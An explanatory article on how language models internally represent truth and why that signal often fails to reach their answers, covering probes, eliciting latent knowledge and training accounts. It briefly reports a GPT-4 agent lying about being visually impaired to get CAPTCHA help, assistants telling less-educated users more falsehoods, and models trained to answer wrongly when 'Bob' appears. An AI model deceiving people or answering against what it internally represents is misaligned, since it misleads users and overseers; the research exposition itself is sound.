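# Getting a language model to think about truth and use it in its answers: prompting and training methods

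## The difference between representing truth, thinking about it and saying it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word. Most developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The finished model can supply many facts, but it also gives false answers, sometimes because it lacks the relevant information. In other cases, its internal computations distinguish the true statement from the false one, but it still outputs the false one. Researchers have tried to correct this second kind of error with better prompts, reasoning before the answer, direct changes to the internal computations, and further training.

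*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) mentions two cases where ignorance is unlikely to explain a model's false statements. Perez and colleagues found that AI assistants output more falsehoods when the prompt contains the biography of a less-educated user. OpenAI documented a GPT-4 agent that got a person to help it past a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out) by claiming to be a human with impaired vision. The agent had written in its working notes, "I should not reveal that I am a robot."

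### One statement inside a model

When a language model reads the sentence "The city of Paris is in France," it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then computes a new list for every token from that token's current list and the lists of the tokens before it. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with every input. Each layer computes them using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one input to the next. A list of several thousand activations is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, which is why researchers speak of directions in activation space.

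After the last layer, the model turns the activations into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. When the text so far is "The city of Paris is in", the token "France" gets a high score.

This procedure doesn't require a judgement about truth, and probable text can be false. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Across a set of such negated sentences, the log probability that the model assigned to a statement correlated negatively with its truth (r = −0.63). For the same sentences without the "not", the correlation was +0.85.

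When a prompt asks a model to answer TRUE or FALSE, the interesting quantity is the logit margin, which is the score for TRUE minus the score for FALSE. It equals log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), because converting the scores to log probabilities subtracts the same constant from both. A positive margin means the model is more likely to answer TRUE than FALSE.

### Probes and AUROC

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, here true or false, from activations. A researcher collects statements with known labels, runs each one through the model, and records the activation x at a chosen layer and token. The probe then computes

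p(x) = σ(θ·x + b),

where θ is a direction in activation space, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits θ and b on some of the statements and tests the probe on others. The model's own weights do not change.

Marks and Tegmark also used a version that needs no fitting. They subtracted the average activation of the false statements (μ⁻) from that of the true ones (μ⁺) to get a direction, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. A new statement scores higher the further its activation lies along this direction. They read the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the statement, where the model appears to collect information about the whole sentence.

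The usual measure of such a classifier is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.5 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the cutoff between "true" and "false", so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. A classifier can therefore rank statements almost perfectly and still give nearly all of them the same label.

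If a probe succeeds, the activations contain a truth signal, a pattern that separates true inputs from false ones. If the pattern is a single direction, it is called a truth direction. Neither term implies that the model believes anything or uses the pattern in its answer. The probe may even have found something other than truth. On plain sentences about cities, a pattern for "these two names are closely associated" would separate true from false equally well, but adding "not" to the sentences would reverse its results. Marks and Tegmark saw signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B, a smaller model in the family. In its early layers, the direction from false to true statements for plain city sentences was opposite to the one for negated city sentences. The two directions were roughly at right angles in deeper layers and aligned only in layers after that. A high AUROC on one sentence template is therefore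 weak evidence that a probe tracks truth in general.

### Four states that can come apart

Suppose a user asks a model whether the sentence "The city of Paris is in Poland" is true. Four different things can be the case.

- The weights store the fact. Given "The city of Paris is in", the model continues with "France".
- The model computes the truth of this particular input. By the time it reaches the full stop, its activations lie on the side where false statements lie.
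- The model uses the truth signal. If a researcher pushed those activations towards the "true" side, the verdict would move towards TRUE.
- The answer is true. The model outputs FALSE.

A model might store the fact but never compute whether the sentence is true. Translating the sentence into Spanish, for example, doesn't depend on where Paris is. For short sentences, the evidence suggests that models often compute a truth signal anyway. Marks and Tegmark fed LLaMA-2-13B and 70B bare statements, without questions or examples that might prime the models to consider truth. The activations for true and false statements still separated clearly along the two directions in which the activations varied most. However, these were simple, uncontroversial sentences chosen because the models very likely understood them, and a false premise in the middle of a long request is a harder case.

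A model can also represent the correct answer internally and still give a false one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answer from the activations in those contexts, even on problems harder than those used to train the probes. Because the researchers introduced the errors on purpose, the result shows that this gap is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary models.

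A probe cannot show whether a model uses the signal, so a researcher has to intervene on the model to find out. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt containing one true and one false statement, each labelled with its verdict, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto instead of Chicago and saved the activations. In the Chicago run, they replaced one activation at a time, at a single token and layer, with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and recorded the logit margin after each swap. The swaps affected the margin in three regions: at the city name, at the end of the statement including its full stop, and at a last group of activations that already encode the verdict.

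The activations at the end of the statement are the natural candidates for a truth signal that the model uses. The swap alone can't confirm this, because it carries over everything those activations contain, and Marks and Tegmark treat the idea as a hypothesis at that point. Their later, more targeted interventions made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. However, the swapping experiment tests whether the model uses the signal under favourable conditions, where the prompt explicitly asks for a verdict and gives examples of how to deliver one.

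A correct answer does not prove that a model used its representation of truth. A model that outputs FALSE for every input will correctly label the claim that Paris is in Poland. A model may also use its representation of truth and still answer incorrectly if its weights store a mistake.

### Burns's worry and Christiano's reply

AI safety researchers' concern about this gap grew out of a thought experiment. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The prediction model would in some sense "know" about the tampering, and the problem is how to extract that knowledge.

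A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, 2022) proposed looking for what models know "distinct from what they say", using a method that searches the activations for a logically consistent pattern and needs no labels. In the same month, Collin Burns discussed at greater length, and more speculatively, how the approach might work on a hypothetical future model far more capable than any human. Of his three worries, the first was that the method was not yet reliable enough, and the third was that it might find human opinion instead of the model's own belief. The second was that the model might have beliefs and yet not "think about" whether a given sentence is true. He meant only that the truth of the sentence might not be useful enough for the model to compute it consistently and represent it in its activations. He compared such a model with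 MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has superhuman concepts but nothing connecting them to language.

Burns thought the worry was serious but probably solvable, and he argued for this in two steps. He first considered a prompt containing very hard questions with their correct answers, where the model has the knowledge to answer and no human does. He predicted that the model would answer further questions of the same kind correctly, because a good predictor of text should expect a run of correct answers to continue. He then claimed that a model that behaves this way must learn to represent whether its input is true, because it can infer from the text whether the speaker has been telling the truth and use that to predict what comes next. No one can run this experiment, because no one has the answers to put into the prompt, so the argument rests on how prediction ought to work.

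If a model did not think about whether a statement is true without being led to, Burns suggested prompting it to do so or adjusting how it is trained. A prompt could, for example, give the model reason to think that a truthful speaker with superhuman knowledge might have written the text. Burns only needed the model to think about whether a statement is true, which he held is much easier to achieve than getting it to output whether the statement is true.

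Paul Christiano, the first author of the camera thought experiment, replied that Worry 2 concerned him most, especially for models that no longer learn from human text. He wanted to know whether such methods would work on a network that plays Go and has never trained on true sentences. He accepted the first claim, and he accepted the second on a suitable reading of "represent", but he was unsure how simple the representation would be to decode. A model trained to score well has learned to use what it knows to give whatever answer scores best. If truth lies along a single direction, "report the truth" is a simpler rule than almost any rule for producing answers that merely look right, and researchers have a good chance of finding it. If extracting the truth takes a long computation, that advantage may disappear. Burns's argument had not convinced him that truth would stay simple to decode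 for things that no human understands.

Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is the simpler rule, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put his own hypothesis at roughly 75 to 80 percent and guessed that Christiano might be at about 60. These estimates are rough, and they are for slightly different claims, since Christiano's was about how easy truth is to decode and Burns's was about whether the model represents truth at all. Most of Burns's 75 to 80 percent came from a qualification in his hypothesis, that it would be easy to make a model represent truth by prompting it or changing its training.

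Burns needed the model only to compute whether an input is true, because a probe can then read that signal without relying on the model's output. For the model's own answers to be true, the signal must also change the answer. These two steps can fail separately, and fixing one may not fix the other. Asking a model to consider whether a claim is true may help if it computes no such signal. Mallen and Belrose's models already compute the signal, so its influence on the output has to change.

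### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model believes. A model that has wrongly learned that Paris is in Belgium is honest but untruthful when it says so. If it said "France" to please the user, it would be truthful but dishonest.

Honesty in this sense presupposes that a model has beliefs, which philosophers dispute. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that something can carry information without believing it. People learn facts from a dictionary, and learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the dictionary and the snow have no beliefs. On their account, a belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone can imagine being head chef at a French restaurant without the falsehood being a defect. The internal states of a model trained only to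 predict text have a different standard, since a false picture of the world would serve their purpose if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model arguably has no beliefs, however accurately its states represent the world. They allow that further training with rewards for truthful answers can give it some, because representing the truth then becomes part of the states' purpose. One may doubt this when the rewards come from human raters, who can reward only what looks true to them.

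Experimenters mostly leave the philosophical question about belief open and use a stand-in, such as a probe's reading or the model's answer to a neutral question. Two benchmarks, or standard tests, reflect the difference between truthfulness and honesty. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. It scores answers against the facts, so a low score may come from ignorance, from imitation of a popular error, or from a truth signal that had no effect on the answer. MASK compares the answer a model gives under pressure to mislead with its answer to a neutral question on the same point. A contradiction between the two counts as dishonesty, even if the answer under pressure happens to be true.

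## Why predicting text teaches a model to track truth

Burns argued, but did not show experimentally, that a good predictor of text must represent whether its input is true. Researchers have since trained small models on artificial text to find out when such a representation forms. If it forms because it improves predictions, models should compute it where the truth of one statement helps predict later text, but may not compute it elsewhere.

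### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can predict the page better by giving "flat" a higher probability.

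They looked for this clustering in *MAVEN-FACT*, a collection in which Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) labelled whether each event mentioned in a document had happened. Among 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were certainly false. If the false mentions were spread at random, both mentions would be false in about 0.044% of pairs from the same document (0.0209 squared). The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

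The labels, however, don't record whether a statement is true. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge from the text alone, and to label an event "certainly false" if, according to the text, it did not happen. In a sentence about a driver who was "unable to stop in time", the event "stop" gets this label even if the sentence is true. The result therefore shows that mentions of events that didn't happen cluster together, not that false statements do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who collected the documents for *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, where outright falsehoods are probably rare, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. The hypothesis is plausible, since conspiracy websites, for example, put many false statements together, but this measurement hardly tests it.

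### What knowing the truth is worth

To see what would follow if the hypothesis held, Ravfogel and colleagues generated texts of four tokens, x y x′ y′. Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are their answers. Each subject x has one correct answer, g(x). With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the list of all answers. The texts have no speakers or style, so the only clue to whether y′ will be correct is whether y was.

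Training penalises a model by −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that ρ is 0.8, the list of answers is very long, and a model has memorised every correct answer but ignores whether y was correct. Its best policy is to give g(x′) a probability of 0.8 and to spread the other 0.2 over the list. On a true text this costs log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits, while a model that knew the text was true would pay nothing. On a false text it costs log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits more than necessary, because the model spread only a fifth of its probability over the list instead of all of it. The average waste is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits per text. In general it is

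H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and falls to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Training data with almost no falsehoods in it gives a model little to gain from telling true from false.

### How a single layer checks a claim

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has one layer, which averages contributions from all the tokens so far. During training, each subject comes to contribute its stored answer with a plus sign and itself with a minus sign, while each answer contributes the subject it belongs to with a plus sign and itself with a minus sign. After "France, Paris" the model adds up

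(+Paris − France) + (+France − Paris),

and everything cancels if the contributions are equally strong. After "France, Rome" it adds up

(+Paris − France) + (+Italy − Rome),

and nothing cancels. The model has in effect compared the answer it remembers with the one it read, and a mismatch leaves a longer vector of activations.

A linear probe can't yet separate the true pairs from the false ones. The activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, because both sums contain the same four contributions. Any linear score therefore has the same total for the two true pairs as for the two false ones, so it can't score both true pairs higher than both false pairs.

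The model then normalises the vector of activations, a routine step in language models that rescales it to a fixed length. Part of the vector only marks the token's position in the text and is the same for every text. If this part has size 1, and the whole vector has length 1.4 after a true pair and 2 after a false one, dividing by the length leaves the constant part at 0.71 after the true pair and 0.5 after the false one. A probe that reads this part can now tell true pairs from false ones.

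The same division makes the model less confident, because dividing by a larger number brings the logits, and therefore the probabilities, closer together. After "France, Rome", a leftover "+Paris" also competes equally with "British" when the model has to give Churchill's nationality. Lower confidence is appropriate here because the next answer will be random.

### Memorising first, checking later

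Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99, without fixing any of its parts in advance. It memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches of training texts, and at that stage it gave the remembered answer a probability close to 1 even in false texts. The linear truth signal appeared abruptly at around batch 7,500, after about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model began giving the remembered answer a lower probability in false texts. They found the same order of events when they trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements.

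Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed the truth signal but did not prevent it. At ρ = 1, where there are no false texts, the signal never appeared. The analysis suggests that the model then learns to attend only to the current subject, because the earlier pair adds no useful information. The simplified model with fixed averaging did form the signal at ρ = 1, because it could not ignore the earlier pair. So a truth signal can also arise as a side effect of how a model stores facts, but the model that could learn what to attend to formed one only when it was useful.

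Tests on full-size models partly supported the hypothesis. When a factual question followed two false sentences, Meta's Llama-3-8B was about four and a half times less likely to give the correct answer than when it followed two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model that merely continues patterns in its prompt would behave the same way.

The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They gave each copy statements in a true or a false context and measured how often it ranked the correct word first, how well a probe distinguished the two contexts, and how much more uncertain the model was after a false context than a true one.

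| Training step | Correct word ranked first | AUROC of the probe | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after false context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The two phases overlap here, with the probe improving while the model is still memorising, perhaps because real training keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model gives a good reason why a truth signal would help a model predict text, but large models probably compute it differently.

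### Truthful and untruthful speakers

An older explanation is that the model tracks what kind of speaker is writing. No source on the internet is right about everything, but sources that are usually right may have other things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) calls such a cluster of sources a persona. It proposes that a model infers the kind of speaker from the context and continues as that speaker would. The truth signal in the model's activations would then be its representation of the kind of speaker.

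Their evidence comes partly from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Before Alpaca had written any of its answer to a TruthfulQA question, a probe on its activations could predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's accuracy was at most about 70%. That is modest, since Alpaca answered only 39% of their test questions truthfully, so always guessing "untruthful" would be right about 60% of the time.

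Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to other questions raised its truthfulness on the test questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not help. A model learns nothing about climate from being told that blood type has no influence on personality, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training switched the model to a different persona. Some of the gain may instead come from learning to answer "no". As they point out, many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training still lowered it to 31%.

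To connect the effect to training data, the researchers built artificial arithmetic datasets. Each text names a speaker and gives an equation. Each operation symbol has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. In one dataset, two speakers nearly always used the true meaning of every symbol and two others nearly always used the false one. In another, each speaker was truthful about a different set of symbols, so no group of speakers was truthful in general.

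In one experiment, researchers trained probes on half of the symbols to predict whether the model's answer would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the model's training data contained a truthful group, and gave erratic results when it didn't. A second experiment tested the model's answers for speakers on a symbol they had never used in training. With a truthful group in the data, the model gave the true answer for a speaker who had been truthful about everything else. Without a truthful group, it gave the false answer for the same speaker, because the most similar speaker in the training data was wrong about that symbol.

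In the version with a truthful group, the activations just before the answer contained both the true and the false answer. Probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of speaker the text named. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached less than 50%. The model seems to compute both answers and then output the one that suits the speaker. Large models may do the same. Mallen and Belrose's models are consistent with this, since they kept the correct answer in their activations while giving the wrong one for "Bob". Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for truthfulness works because it only has to change which answer the model gives.

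### Truth as a by-product of compression

A more recent account relies on compression rather than on neighbouring statements or speakers. The penalty −log₂ p is also the number of bits needed to encode a token, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. A model can store the rules of correct arithmetic once, but it has to memorise random mistakes one by one. Training might therefore favour truth over random errors, but not over errors that follow an equally simple rule.

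Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on mathematical problems that each appear twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to all the solutions his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random. When the errors followed one consistent rule, it scored 48.8%, slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter. Three smaller models did not favor correct solutions with either kind of error, though the measure understates the correct share at those sizes.

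Studies of contradictory data more often test whether a model ranks the correct solution above one wrong solution. On that test, the 86-million-parameter model scored 87.4% when the errors were random. Most of this apparent preference for the correct solution is an illusion, because a model that splits its probability for wrong answers among a dozen versions will rank the correct one above each of them without favouring it over all of them combined.

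In the revised version of his paper, Krestnikov withdraws compression as the explanation and keeps it only as motivation. If compression were the cause, a false rule that takes more storage should lose more probability to the truth. But when he increased the number of constants in the rule from 1 to 64, the correct share fell from 55.6% to 51.3% instead of rising. The predictability of the wrong answer mattered more. In models of 474 million parameters, the correct share was 55% when nothing in the problem indicated which wrong answer the data would contain, and 43% when the model could learn to tell from a single digit. Even then, the correct solution got more probability than the wrong one the digit indicated. The rule with a single constant is an exception, since it is perfectly consistent and still lost probability to the truth. Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

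### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts allow a model trained only on text to favour true statements, so only unusual cases can distinguish them. One such case is a sober, well-written article that gets a familiar fact wrong. If the truth signal records the kind of speaker, it should read "true" at first, because the article is written like a reliable source. If the signal comes from checking claims against memory, it should read "false" as soon as the error appears. When the article states an obscure fact that the model never memorised, the model can't check it against memory, but the article's style can still affect the signal.

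A bare question is another such case. It makes no claim to check, so being able to predict a truthful answer from the question alone favours the speaker account. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, which a model could catch by checking its memory, so the Alpaca result doesn't settle whether the speaker account is right.

Krestnikov's results suggest that a model has no general tendency to reject a consistent system of falsehoods, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory, when those falsehoods are as common as the truth. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models could still distinguish a consistent false system from the true one, because different speakers used each system. But nothing in the data indicated which system was true. The researchers assigned the labels at random, and with the labels swapped the same model would have an equally good "truth signal".

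These mechanisms can coexist. A large model can draw on memorised facts and on cues about speakers, and it would predict text best by using both.

### Training data that would strengthen the signal

Under the speaker and co-occurrence accounts, a model learns to track the truth of statements if doing so helps to predict the text that follows. That fits Marks and Tegmark's finding of a truth signal for bare statements, since whether a statement's truth will matter depends on text the model hasn't yet processed. These accounts also imply that the signal need not make a model more truthful. In the toy texts, training rewards a model for detecting a false answer and then giving the next correct answer a lower probability.

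Several consequences for training data follow, at least on paper.

- Removing every false document might weaken the signal, since at ρ = 1 the freely trained toy model never learned it.
- False text would be more useful in documents of its own than scattered among true statements, because scattering destroys the correlation that makes the signal worth computing.
- Labels could work in either direction. Joshi and colleagues suggest that verdicts from fact-checking websites may already help models to group true and false statements. But if every document opened with a reliable tag saying "true" or "false", a model could read the tag and would gain nothing from checking the claims themselves.

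Experiments so far have tested parts of this on a small scale. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the share of false texts, and Joshi and colleagues changed whether truthful speakers formed a group. Krestnikov changed the structure of the errors, mostly in mathematics. He also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models of up to 86 million parameters, trained on equal amounts of original and altered text, preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs. He concludes that coordinated errors could get past filters that rely on errors being diverse. None of these researchers changed the pretraining data of a full-size language model and then measured its truth signal, so the advice remains a hypothesis.

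### When the most frequent answer is wrong

In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, "true" means the answer that most often follows a subject in the training data. The model has no other access to the facts. If most texts repeated a popular misconception, the same mechanism would store the misconception and treat a correction as the mismatch. Frequency also had a strong effect in Krestnikov's experiments. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, models preferred the error in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% at 80 to 20.

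Real text gives a model more evidence about what is true than the toy texts do, because facts constrain one another (a city in France is also in Europe). A model that uses such links might detect that a popular claim conflicts with other facts. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test of whether models follow what is true or merely what sounds true. The prompt contained examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true, with no steady improvement.

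## How much of the truth signal reaches the answer, and where it is lost

A model may compute a truth signal because it helps predict text, without using it in its answers. A probe alone can't show whether the model uses it. Researchers have therefore asked what else a signal must do to count as something like a belief. They have also measured how often the signal favours the right answer when the model gives the wrong one.

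### What makes a truth signal like a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each of which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: a probe that reads the signal should be right about facts that the model very likely has right.
- Coherence: the readings should fit together. If "Paris is in France" scores high, "Paris is not in France" should score low, and rewording a sentence should make little difference.
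- Uniformity: the same probe should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model should draw on the signal, together with other information, to determine its output.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects truth, because researchers can test it only on statements whose truth is settled. Among these, the true statements are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that are easy to verify online, so the probe may have learned either of those properties instead. In earlier work, the same two philosophers tested a type of probe that had scored over 80% on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when they added negated statements, even after training on other negated sentences.

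Researchers can test a signal for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent signal can't rate both "even" and "odd" as true. Burns's label-free method relies on this. But a signal that tracks "true in some imaginary world" would be just as coherent as one that tracks "true". Uniformity is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might track truth by a different method for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no single signal to read.

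Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with the example of someone who is about to go out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher pushes the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side. If the model then recommends the newspaper, its advice depended on the signal. Use in this sense doesn't imply honesty, because a deceptive model would also need to track the truth. Its answers would depend on the signal in the opposite way.

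### Changing the signal to see if the answer changes

Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test of this kind in 2023. They gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two labelled translations, one false ("fruta" means "goat") and one true ("carne" means "meat"), followed by a third for the model to label. At the end of the third statement, they added a truth direction to the model's activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They had found the direction using other statements, such as ones about cities, and scaled it so that adding it once would shift the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe.

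They measured the effect on D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. For false statements, the effect is

(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

It is 0 if the change did nothing and 1 if the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the change raises the first figure to 0.59. The effect is then 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. These are some of the actual effects in LLaMA-2-13B:

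| Statements used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "x is larger than y" | Difference of averages | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

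The first two directions classified the translations about equally well, but one had roughly twice the effect of the other. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on translations but its direction much less effective. How well a direction predicts truth is evidently a poor guide to how much the model's answer depends on it.

Marks and Tegmark derived the direction in the last row from text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, yet it changed the verdicts substantially. They suggest that this is because true translations are also much more probable than false ones. A large effect therefore shows that the output depends on a direction, but the direction may represent more than truth.

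### How much models know but don't output

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), the first careful comparison of probes with answers, found little sign that models' answers contradicted information they held internally. It studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early open models. On science exam questions, GPT-J's output probabilities picked the right answer 84.1% of the time, and a probe did so 88.6% of the time. On CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, the figures were 50.4% and 71.0%.

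When the probe and the model disagreed, usually at least one of them was unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. A weighted average of the two scored 90.5% on the science questions, better than either alone, so the model's output contained some information that the probe missed. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions and answers, its answers beat the original model's probe on two of the three datasets.

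The later study *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives hidden knowledge an exact definition. It scores several correct and incorrect answers to one question and calculates K, the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. K is close to an AUROC for a single question. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K across questions than any score based on its output probabilities.

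One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct, and four other candidates are wrong, which makes eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
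| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe scores the correct answer higher in every pair, but it scores no answer above 0.5. With the usual cutoff, it would have classified both correct answers as incorrect.

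Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used a language model to judge which answers were correct. The probe, which was trained on separate questions, had a higher K than the best output score for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. This is a relative difference, such as a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5. It was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

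In 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked it above every wrong one. This limits the gain from generating many answers and picking the best. Picking by probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

In every setting, asking the model whether a given answer was correct ranked answers better than using the probability that the model would write them. So some of the knowledge missing from what a model writes is available when it evaluates an answer. This mostly explains Llama-3-8B's small gap, since its probe beat the other output scores by much more.

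### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced the signal from the activations to the answer to find where it is lost. They mainly studied Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They gave it 600 logic problems, each with a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and told it to answer YES or NO, in one word, to whether the conclusion followed. Every problem appeared twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with a conclusion made invalid by a single edit. Most of the edits reversed a claim, for example by inserting "not", and the rest swapped names or parts of the sentence. The problems test validity rather than truth about the world, but the model still has to judge a statement.

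Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its answers showed no ability to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

Probing the activations gave a different result. The problems had 30 logical structures, and the researchers trained a linear probe on 29 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.96. A probe still scored 0.82 with the premises removed, because an edited conclusion often sounds less plausible on its own. But when the edit kept the same words and only swapped the roles of two things, the probe without premises fell to 0.59, while the probe with premises stayed at 0.92. The model was therefore comparing at least some conclusions with the premises.

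The researchers then measured the logit margin between YES and NO. Without any training, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, so most of the signal had reached the model's output scores. The signal did not affect the answer because every margin was above zero, the threshold for YES, and the model therefore always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

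### Moving the threshold

The following example uses four invented margins to show how this happens and how to repair it. A model has to say whether each statement is true.

| Statement | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | 6.1 | YES | YES |
| Lima is in Peru | 4.9 | YES | YES |
| Oslo is in Chile | 4.0 | YES | NO |
| Cairo is in Japan | 2.6 | YES | NO |

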